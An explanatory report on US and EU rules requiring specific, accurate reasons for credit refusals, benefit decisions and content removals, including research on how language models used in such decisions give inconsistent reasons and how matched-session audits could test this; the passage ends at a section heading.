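Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, refusing credit is an "adverse action". The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained that the lender can either give its reasons in that notice or tell applicants they have a right to request them. Applicants who are only told of this right may never learn the reasons if they don't ask.

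The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, requires in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring model must disclose every principal factor, even one whose link to repayment is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. If a language model explains a refusal with a plausible factor that wasn't used in the score, the lender has broken this rule.

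The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Such short labels are easy to standardise, but an applicant who reads "number of accounts" can't tell whether they have too many or too few.

Regulation B includes sample forms on which a lender ticks reasons such as insufficient income or length of employment. Lenders may use all or part of these forms or design their own, according to the copy of the rules that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. A standard list keeps the wording uniform, but ticking the nearest box isn't enough if the form doesn't list the real factor.

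Some lenders automatically refuse anyone who has, for example, declared bankruptcy, and they must then disclose that specific factor. The commentary does not cover an applicant who fails two such tests, as Ruth and Omar failed two benefit limits. A lender whose software stops at the first failure could argue that only that factor caused the refusal.

The commentary also doesn't fit well with a language model that reads bank statements and recommends a decision. It requires reasons to come from the scored factors in a scoring system, and from what "the person making the decision" reviewed in a judgemental system. A language model may have no scored factors, and it is not a person. The duty to give accurate reasons still applies, but the commentary doesn't explain how to find them.

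### Two lawful lists of reasons

Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender whose score uses dozens of factors therefore has to choose among them, and the commentary describes two methods. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, which is taken either from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants.

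As in the earlier example of utilisation and late payments, the choice of comparison group can change the order of the reasons. It can also change which reasons appear. Suppose an applicant's five-factor score is 20 points below a lender's pass mark.

| Factor | Points below applicants who just passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 7 | 8 |
| Late payments | 5 | 9 |
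| Age of oldest account | 4 | 5 |
| Recent credit applications | 3 | 3 |
| Income | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 29 |

If the lender gives four reasons, comparing the applicant with those who just passed puts recent credit applications on the list, while comparing them with all applicants puts income there instead. Both letters are lawful, and the applicant, score and refusal are the same. But the applicant would learn only from the first letter that applying for more credit cards has been hurting their chances.

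A lender may calculate the averages while developing the score or while using it. It may also use any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either method. The commentary gives no measure of similarity, and the two approved methods can produce different results, so lenders have considerable latitude in choosing a third. Lenders that use SHAP or a similar technique have to show that it meets this test.

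A lender that wants uniform reasons has to choose one method, one set of averages and one rule for ties, and apply them to everyone. The commentary does not prohibit this.

### A second list from the credit bureau

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that used a credit score in its decision to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. The lender must list these factors in order of importance, while Regulation B has no rule on the order of the reasons it requires.

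The key factors explain the credit score, which may be only part of the reason for the refusal, so the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the principal reasons under the ECOA. One letter can therefore list high card balances as a key factor in a mediocre score and insufficient income as a principal reason for the refusal. Both may be true, but an applicant who mistakes the key factors for the reasons for the refusal may pay down their cards and be refused again.

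The notice also depends on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it. Two tenants with identical missed rent payments could get different letters if one lender bought a report and the other read the applicant's bank statements, and only the first tenant would learn of a company whose records they could dispute.

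### Which federal guidance on AI still stands?

The CFPB issued two circulars, 2022-03 and 2023-03, on how these rules apply to AI. In the first, it stated that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the second, it warned lenders not to rely on the sample forms when their models use kinds of data the forms don't cover. For instance, a lender that refused someone because of what they had bought, and where, would have to be more specific than "purchasing history".

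The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, generally because its policy was no longer to issue guidance, and it did not question their content.

The withdrawal had a limited effect, because the circulars interpreted duties that remain in the Act, the regulation and the commentary. A lender still has to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it scored, and neither the regulation nor the commentary makes an exception for complex models. But lenders have lost the bureau's clearest statement on this point, and applicants can no longer cite it.

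CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended Regulation B and took effect on 21 July. NCLC lists three major changes, which concern discrimination claims, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None concerns the reasons in a notice, but the change to discrimination claims affects what an applicant can do about unequal reasons.

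### Notice and hearing for benefits

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered New York City's practice of ending welfare payments before giving recipients a full hearing. The Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required the hearing to come first, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on in the meantime. The city had to send timely notice with detailed reasons. Recipients could then answer in person and question hostile witnesses. The official had to base the decision on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, and state the reasons and evidence behind it.

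Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court did not require a hearing before the government ended someone's disability benefits. To decide what procedure is due, it weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

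Applied to Ruth's letter, this test favours listing both limits. Her interest in the benefit is substantial, and adding a line takes almost no work because the agency already holds both figures. Some people in her position will have a mistaken savings figure on file, and they can't correct it if the agency never mentions it. This matters even if, as the agency could object, the missing ground didn't make its decision wrong.

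*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants like Ruth have the same constitutional protection, though many lower courts have held that they do. The programmes' regulations cover applicants too.

Medicaid notices must clearly state the specific reasons for an action and cite the regulations that support it. SNAP notices of a cut must explain the reason in easily understandable language. In both programmes, the agency usually has to send notice at least ten days before it reduces or ends benefits, and people who request a hearing in time can often keep their benefits until it is over. Medicaid's rule refers to "reasons" and SNAP's to "the reason", so Ruth has a stronger textual argument for a complete list under Medicaid. Even so, SNAP's singular wording would be a weak justification for leaving out a limit that she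 also exceeded.

### Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho's Medicaid programme gave adults with developmental disabilities individual budgets for care outside institutions, and software calculated the amounts. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state sent people their new figures without explaining the reductions, and at first it treated the formula as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting the recipients because the notices probably violated due process and Medicaid's rules.

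In 2016 the trial court also found that the tool produced arbitrary results. The state had built it from a small set of flawed data and had not tested it properly. Better letters alone could not have solved this, since a faithful explanation would have described a formula with no sound basis. But the recipients needed a lawsuit to find the problem because nobody had given them the reasons.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled and older people received. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a set number of hours. Some people lost a large share of their care. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal judge found the state's notices to recipients inadequate because they did not properly explain the cuts. In *Ledgerwood*, other recipients sued in state court, and in 2018 a judge struck down the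 new system because the state had not given the public proper notice of the rule change. The litigation also exposed coding errors, including a failure to account properly for cerebral palsy.

The state had defended the algorithm as more objective than nurses, who could give similar patients different hours. Such consistency is an advantage, but people also need to be able to check how the system treated them. A letter citing a lower tier would have given the reason for the cut, but someone with cerebral palsy would have needed the underlying facts to notice the error. If every notice had omitted those facts, nobody affected could have found the mistake from their notice.

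### Language models in eligibility work

In benefits work, Michigan has an AI tool that checks cases for staff, and Nevada has a model that drafts rulings. Propel's *Beyond Average* reports that states are starting to build language models into eligibility decisions. Propel links this to the 2025 federal budget law, which pushes states to meet tighter deadlines and make fewer errors.

Propel tested how a model handles cases that experienced people might disagree on. It wrote five fictional SNAP cases and had one model read each in the roles of a legal aid lawyer, an eligibility worker and a state SNAP director. In one case, Maria lives with her former partner Jordan because neither can afford to leave their shared lease. They say they buy and cook food separately, but they share a fridge, and Jordan has sometimes covered part of the rent. If Jordan belongs to Maria's household, their combined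 income is over the limit.

As the lawyer, the model assigned 80% to Jordan being outside the household. As the eligibility worker, it assigned 50% to seeking further verification, because the shared fridge and rent payments seemed likely to draw an auditor's criticism. As the director, it also leaned towards verification, at 46%, but to survive an audit and keep decisions consistent across the office. The same model, given the same file, thus favoured the same next step as worker and as director, but for different reasons.

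These results depend heavily on the role descriptions. When Propel gave the model only a job title, all three answers were about the same. They differed when the description also covered who reviews the person's work and which mistakes have consequences for them. Since Propel wrote those pressures into the prompts and checked whether the descriptions reproduced the expected readings, the experiment doesn't measure how often real officials disagree. It does show that an agency can change the grounds through general instructions that never mention the applicant. If two county offices wrote different instructions for the same model, the reasons Maria gets could depend on where she lives.

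People who have been refused SNAP already complain about inconsistency among human caseworkers. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, 2025) interviewed ten people who had been rejected at least once. The interviewees described denial letters too vague to help them fix the problem, so some reapplied without knowing what to change. One asked whether a caseworker would treat money lent by a relative as a loan or as income, and wanted a standard answer.

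The participants also read a simulated rejection letter and questioned a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had given Indiana's policy manual. Many liked its explanations, and some expected such systems to make caseworkers' interpretations more consistent. Five accepted its answers without checking them, even though the researchers had warned that it could be wrong. Others said they would look for an official website or call the SNAP office.

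Ten interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are. The participants came from a Reddit forum, and nine of the ten had a bachelor's or professional degree, so they were probably more at ease with such tools than most applicants. Jo and colleagues did not measure how often the answers were correct or whether two people with the same question got the same answer. A model whose answers change between sessions could recreate the inconsistency that people find with caseworkers and hope to avoid, and applicants who don't check its answers would be unlikely to notice.

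### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes it as focused on transparency and consumer rights. The AI company xAI had challenged the old law in court, and a federal order had required the Justice Department to set up a task force against state AI laws. According to the National Law Review, the replacement makes many of xAI's claims moot. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless the litigation delays it.

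Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about credit, housing, jobs, public benefits and several other matters. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask for help correcting wrong data, and for human review where this is "commercially reasonable".

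The statute does not expressly require the organisation to give its principal reasons. The state's August draft of detailed rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added that duty. The reasons had to be specific and accurate, and an organisation that couldn't accurately explain them would be in breach. This is close to the position the CFPB withdrew in 2025. The draft also required disclosure of any personal data that led to an automatic denial, which would give Ruth a good argument for seeing both limits.

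The draft was otherwise undemanding. It accepted "health condition information" as a specific reason, although this doesn't tell people which condition counted or why. It allowed, but did not require, organisations to publish their most common outputs and the share of people who received each. Such figures would help people compare outcomes but not the reasons for them.

Colorado has since adopted its final rules. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a request for human review. The final wording, not the August draft, will determine which reasons people receive.

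The law has large gaps. It excludes content moderation and the mere communication of decisions, so a model that only writes the letter for an official's own decision probably falls outside it, as it does under the EU's AI Act. The law lists public benefits but applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency. It also exempts most decisions by organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include Medicaid programmes. A lender whose ECOA notice also meets Colorado's requirements doesn't have to send a second one.

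Only the attorney general can enforce the law. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, criticises its many exemptions and the lack of a right for individuals to sue. Organisations must keep records for three years, and these may include the version of the tool they used. The attorney general could use such records to find out whether the reasons given to people changed after an update, which a person could not tell from their own letter alone.

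### California and the federal government

California's privacy regulator has rules for businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as lending and housing. People can ask these businesses to explain the system's logic and how they used its output to decide about them. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. But the state's privacy law generally exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules don't apply to much of ordinary bank lending. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt.

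California's rules also don't apply to government agencies. A separate state law covers agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about benefits. They must disclose that they use it and explain how to reach a human, but the law doesn't require the AI's reasons to be consistent.

The main guidance for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people, such as whether they get a federal benefit. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. Under a 2024 predecessor, agencies also had to notify people harmed by AI-influenced decisions, but the new memorandum dropped this requirement.

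| Rule | Decisions covered | What the affected person can get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Credit, housing, benefits and other areas, with exemptions | Description of the decision and the tool's role; sometimes human review | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | Significant decisions by businesses with little human involvement | The system's logic and how the business used its output | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
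| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI used by federal agencies | Human review and appeal where appropriate | Deadline for compliance passed in April 2026 |

The memorandum should cover Medicare's AI trial because Medicare is a federal programme. The memorandum does not bind the states that run Medicaid and SNAP, so Ruth would have to rely on those programmes' rules and on due process.

### When both people are refused

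Suppose a lender refuses a man and a woman with otherwise identical files, but gives him four accurate reasons and her only one. The ECOA bans discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction", which Regulation B defines as every aspect of the applicant's dealings with the lender. That plausibly includes the notice of refusal, so her claim would not fail just because both were refused. She would have to show that her sex caused the difference. If changing only the sex in her file reliably made the lender's model give all four reasons, that would be strong evidence.

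It would be harder to challenge a mistake that the model makes with everyone but that affects women more often, like GPT-4o mini's false statements about work experience. The challenge would be a disparate impact claim, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination, and the CFPB's 2026 amendments state that the ECOA does not allow such claims. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the bureau had already stopped using them in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

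It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Mondaq notes that disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A woman may therefore be able to bring a disparate impact claim over a refused mortgage but not over a refused car loan.

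For public benefits, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes with federal funding. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination.

The difference between Ruth's and Omar's letters is unrelated to any protected characteristic. The Constitution's equal protection clause can still help a person, even just one, whom the government intentionally treats differently from others without a rational basis. But if a language model picked "income" for Ruth and "savings" for Omar at random, nobody intended to treat them differently.

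Courts can also overturn arbitrary decisions by agencies. In *Westar Energy v. FERC* (2007), a federal appeals court described treating like cases alike as a fundamental norm of administrative procedure. That case involved a federal agency, but state law often has similar protections. As in English law, an agency would struggle to justify choosing at random which limit to mention. But courts usually disregard an error that didn't affect the result, and both applicants exceeded both limits, so Ruth might gain nothing by proving that the agency acted inconsistently.

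Due process may offer Ruth more. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that pupils suspended without proper procedures could recover nominal damages even if the suspensions were justified. So if Ruth has a constitutional right to adequate notice, she doesn't have to prove that she qualified for the benefit. She would argue that her letter was incomplete and use Omar's as evidence. The agency would reply that the ground it gave her was true and that she could have challenged it. But winning that challenge alone would not have got her the benefit.

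## What must platforms tell users whose posts are removed?

The US rules on credit and benefits don't cover content moderation. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain why they removed a post and to send a copy of each explanation to a public database. Researchers can study hundreds of millions of these explanations. But the copies leave out the post, so researchers can't easily tell whether people who posted the same thing got the same reasons.

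### What the notice must contain

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers removals and other restrictions, such as showing a post to fewer people or suspending an account. If a platform acts because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its own terms, it must tell the user:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
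- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the post
- whether software found the post or helped to make the decision
- which law or which part of the terms the platform relied on, and why the post breaks it
- how to contest the decision

The explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and detailed enough for the user to contest the decision effectively. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the Act sets no benchmark for this, leaving the level of detail largely to the platforms. Courts can still find a notice inadequate, as an Amsterdam court did in 2024 when it held that X had breached Article 17 by limiting the visibility of a Dutch user's account without properly explaining why.

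In the earlier example, a platform removed two identical rifle listings, one as a banned firearm sale and the other as spam. Article 17 doesn't require the platform to compare the two notices, but each notice must give the facts and the rule the platform relied on. If the platform removed both listings because of the rifle, the spam notice breaches the Act whatever the other seller was told. Article 14 also requires platforms to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. The second seller could argue that citing different rules for identical listings isn't objective, although that article covers restrictions, not explanations.

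### What the public database shows

Under Article 24(5), platforms must send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's Transparency Database, without personal data. Each entry follows a form with 35 fields. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), the fields include the date of the post, the date of the decision, the type of content and the kind of rule the post broke.

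Two platforms could give their users the same reason and record it differently on the form. A platform has to choose one of seventeen categories for each decision, and Ranucci and colleagues found that the categories overlap. For a rifle listing, it could choose "unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" or the catch-all category for other violations of its terms, which has a sub-entry for goods that the platform doesn't allow. Both are accurate, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

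Ranucci and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 sort passages from 447 policy documents covering 31 services into the seventeen categories. The catch-all received 21.4% of the assignments, more than any other category. This part of the study is weak because a human reader who checked a sample agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all assignments. But the overlap doesn't depend on the model, because it is visible in the published list.

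A notice can rely on a platform's own terms and still be specific, for example by quoting the exact clause against selling firearms. Such a notice would count towards the 2024 estimate that over 99.8% of statements of reasons rely on the platform's terms and not on a law. That estimate has been cited as a sign of vague reporting, but relying on the terms doesn't in itself make a statement vague.

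*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the totals in the platforms' own transparency reports. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms, and its two columns should match.

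| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

X submits statements only about allegedly illegal content. It described almost all of these posts as synthetic media and said it made almost all of its decisions without automation on the day the post appeared. Trujillo and colleagues find this implausible. Other platforms submit statements that reveal little. Pinterest, for example, listed the content type as "other" in every statement and usually added only the label "Pin", which can mean an image or a video.

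Platforms also differ widely in how much automation they declare. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, while X marked almost none. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. They may define "fully automated" differently in the database and in the reports. But if their notices to users match the database, many people whose posts were removed by software alone have been told that a human was involved.

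The database can reveal missing statements, long delays and contradictions like these, but no one can tell whether a platform gives uniform reasons without seeing the posts. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 gun listings and 1,000 spam posts. If it labels each one correctly, the database will show 1,000 removals for guns and 1,000 for spam. If it picks each label by coin toss, the database will show roughly the same totals, even though about half the users got the wrong reason.

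An entry in the database may also differ from the notice the user received. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examines the contents of 25 real entries, one from each of 25 platforms, but not the notices sent to users.

### Do models give the same reason for the same post?

Experiments can fill part of this gap, because the researchers choose the posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and judged each by hand. They found signs that Bluesky's moderation, which combines software and human reviewers, treats similar posts differently. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had left up but that closely resembled posts it had labelled, the researchers judged 34.6% to break the rules.

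The researchers then gave several models Bluesky's policy, split into 177 rules, and asked them to label the posts. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, usually chose the same label. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. Each model kept 95–96% of its labels when given a longer or shorter version of the policy.

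For these 1,000 posts, the models also had to quote the rules that supported their decisions. Majumdar and colleagues ranked the rules by how often each model cited them and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.82 on posts where the two models agreed on the label and 0.58 where they disagreed. The higher correlation is less reassuring than it seems because it has the same weakness as the database. It compares totals, and two models could cite the harassment rule equally often without ever citing it for the same post.

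One post contained a crude insult directed at Christ and at the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it "intolerance" because it targeted Christian belief, while Qwen3.5 labelled it "rude" because of the language. A platform might restrict the post for either reason, but the author would have to argue about religion to contest the first and about tone to contest the second. People may also disagree about which answer is right. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had decided better in such disagreements, and their agreement was only 0.27 on a similar scale.

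A platform that uses a single model avoids disagreements between models, but that model can still label the same post differently in different languages. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, asked five models to label about 4,500 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original Urdu and then in English translation. The share of posts that got a different label in English ranged from 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31.6% for Qwen2.5. Some of these changes affect only the reason for removal, as when a post moves from "hateful" to "offensive", but others affect the decision itself. The models labelled 2.4% to 9.9% of posts normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English.

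The translation accounts for some of the difference. In a smaller test of 125 posts with three of the models, labels changed on 12.0–15.2% of posts when Google translated them and on 19.2–24.8% when a weaker system did. The English control posts showed no changes, but only because of how the researchers set up the test, so it is unclear how many labels would have changed if a model had read the same Urdu post twice.

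Random variation can't explain a similar result for Tamil, because the classifier used in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) doesn't sample at random when it scores a text. Posts with low scores stay up, posts with high scores get flagged, and those in between go to a human reviewer. When the researchers used software to rewrite 3,017 English posts in a mixture of Tamil and English, the action changed for 26.5% of them. The share sent to human review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the first batch of rewrites as faulty, so a few of the remaining pairs may still differ in meaning.

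Platforms increasingly put their policy in the prompt, where it is easy to change. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this approach on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as friendly or proud terms. Eight moderation systems, four of them general-purpose models, classified each use as reclaimed or derogatory. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

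This suggests that a platform could rewrite its policy and get different explanations for largely the same removals. But Chance and Chang compared the words typical of the explanations, so the models may have copied words from the new definitions while relying on the same grounds. Most of the models were also from 2024 or earlier.

Model updates can have a similar effect without any change to the policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports undocumented changes over time in what models refuse to discuss, and differences between models from the same company. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%. These figures cover the models' own answers, not users' posts, but a platform that moderates with such a model could inherit the changes. Repeated runs would probably add more variation, as they did in Suzuki's tests.

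### Complaints and reversals

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform about a decision, free of charge. The platform must handle complaints in a non-discriminatory and non-arbitrary way and give reasons for the outcome. Software can make the original decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints. The Act doesn't specify how closely they must supervise, so a reviewer could end up skimming a model's drafts, like the Nevada referee.

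Users have contested 165 million moderation decisions this way, according to a Commission review published in February 2026 and summarised in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People are more likely to complain when they think they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong.

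The reversal rate also misses many wrong reasons. If the seller whose rifle listing was removed as "spam" complains, the reviewer will see a gun for sale and keep the listing down. The removal will then count as correct in the statistics, even though the stated reason was false. To count such errors, a platform would have to record separately whether the reviewer confirmed the removal and the stated reason.

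Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Its decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith. The largest set of recent figures comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions.

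| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The centre saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| The centre saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore won about 88% of these disputes, but mostly because the platform hadn't sent the material. When the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. That figure includes complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up. For removed posts alone, the figure was 52%, based on almost 600 decisions. The rate was highest, at 65%, for posts removed under rules on restricted goods and services, although there were only 100 of these.

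These reviews give more information about reasons than the platforms' own figures do, because the centre checks whether the decision was consistent with the platform's policies. A default decision gives no information about the reason. It may not help the user much either, since the platform doesn't have to restore the post or account. The centre says it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

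A specific reason for a removal is of little use to a user who can't respond to it. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain why they were appealing or submit evidence. A user whose breast cancer leaflet had been removed as nudity, for example, could appeal but couldn't explain that the picture was medical. Meta has promised to add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

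The Commission made these commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta avoided a fine as a result (CNA, *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*, 2026). The commitments improve what users can tell Meta, but they do not cover how specific or consistent Meta's own explanations must be.

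### Naming the rule

Meta has faced pressure on that point from its Oversight Board, which it created and funds to review some of its moderation decisions. In one of its first cases, in January 2021, the board considered a post with a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. Facebook had removed the post under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The user said the post criticised Donald Trump, and the board ordered Facebook to restore it. The board also recommended that Facebook always tell users the specific rule it is enforcing against them.

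The board repeated this advice in later cases. In its annual report for 2022, it said that in three areas, including hate speech, Meta had begun telling people worldwide which specific policy they had violated. Article 17 also requires the platform to explain why the post breaks that policy.

There is some evidence that explanations affect what users do next. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for platforms that want to automate them. But Reddit's moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so more often for users who seemed willing to learn.

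*Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (Matias, 2019) reports a randomised experiment that avoids this problem. The experiment displayed the rules at the top of some Reddit discussions and not others. Newcomers were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules when they could see them. This supports the idea that some people break rules because they don't know them, but it doesn't show what an explanation achieves after a removal.

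Platforms have reason to be wary of giving too much detail, since a seller who knows why a listing was caught may disguise the next one. The Reddit study can't rule this out, because a drop in removals could mean that people had learned to avoid detection rather than follow the rules.

A removal notice can help users evade moderation if it reveals how the platform detected the post. A seller who reads "Our software matched the word 'Remington' next to a price" learns that misspelling the brand may avoid detection. "We removed your listing because it offers a rifle, and we ban firearm sales" gives away nothing beyond the public rules. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires this second kind of explanation. The platform must also disclose that it used software, but not which signals the software looked for. It can therefore give a specific reason for the removal and keep its detection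 methods private.

This is harder when the signal that flags a post is nearly the same as the ground for removing it. If a platform removes posts because an account published 50 of them in an hour, an honest explanation may lead a spammer to publish 49. The Act deals with the clearest cases by exempting deceptive, high-volume commercial content from Article 17. Coded hate speech remains difficult, because telling users which phrase broke the rule helps some of them choose another. But someone wrongly accused of using a code word can hardly contest the decision without knowing which word it was.

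Vague notices also do little to stop determined evaders, who can learn by trial and error. Suppose a model removes a borderline post in 90% of independent runs. Someone who posts it ten times without reading any of the notices has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one copy through, unless the platform recognises the copies or suspends the account.

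## How can consistency across sessions and users be audited?

A person who has only their own letter can't tell whether another session would have given them a different reason. The organisation that runs the system, or an auditor it lets in, can check by sending one case through several times as different users and counting how often the reasons match. The count needs a baseline from repeated runs for the same user, because a language model's letters vary even then. Veldanda's comparison of 400 pairs of explanations lacked this baseline.

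### A matched-session audit

An audit of the benefit that Ruth and Omar applied for could go like this:

1. Write or select cases that cover the main grounds, including people who fail one rule, people who fail several, and cases that call for judgement. Where the rules settle the answer, record in advance which grounds a correct letter would list.
2. Make two versions of each case, user A and user B, that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the applicant's name or the language of their statement.
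3. Run each version in a fresh session, with the same prompt, settings and model that real applicants get. Run user A twice and user B once.
4. Reduce each letter to the decision, the grounds in order, the facts relied on and the route of appeal. Whoever does this should not know which user the letter was for.
5. Compare user A's two letters with each other, and then user A's first letter with user B's.

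The two versions can easily differ by more than the auditor intended. A new address may change the rent allowance, and a new age may make another rule apply. Rewriting Ruth's statement in another dialect also changes its wording, which can affect the answer by itself. So if user B's text is a rewrite, user A's second run should also use a rewrite, in the original dialect.

Unannounced model updates can also distort the comparison. If the auditor ran all of user A's sessions on Monday and all of user B's on Thursday, an update on Wednesday would look like a difference between users. The auditor can avoid this by running the three sessions for each case close together, in random order.

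The mix of test cases can strongly affect the result. Suppose 90% of the cases fail only one limit, so the letters for each case always name the same ground, and the other 10% fail both. If the system picks one of the two limits by coin toss, its letters will match in half of those harder cases and in 95% of all cases. An agency could make the system sound consistent by publishing only the 95% figure, so the auditor should separately report the 50% figure for people who failed both limits.

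Matched sessions also start from a finished file, so they miss differences in how caseworkers put the file together. The *Phase One Report* (2025) of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits describes the same gap in Social Security's quality reviews. Reviewers check a state office's disability decision against the file the office assembled, and nobody knows whether bias affects what goes into that file. If a caseworker asks Omar for three bank statements and Ruth for one, their letters may differ for a reason that rerunning the model would not reveal.

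### Turning letters into grounds

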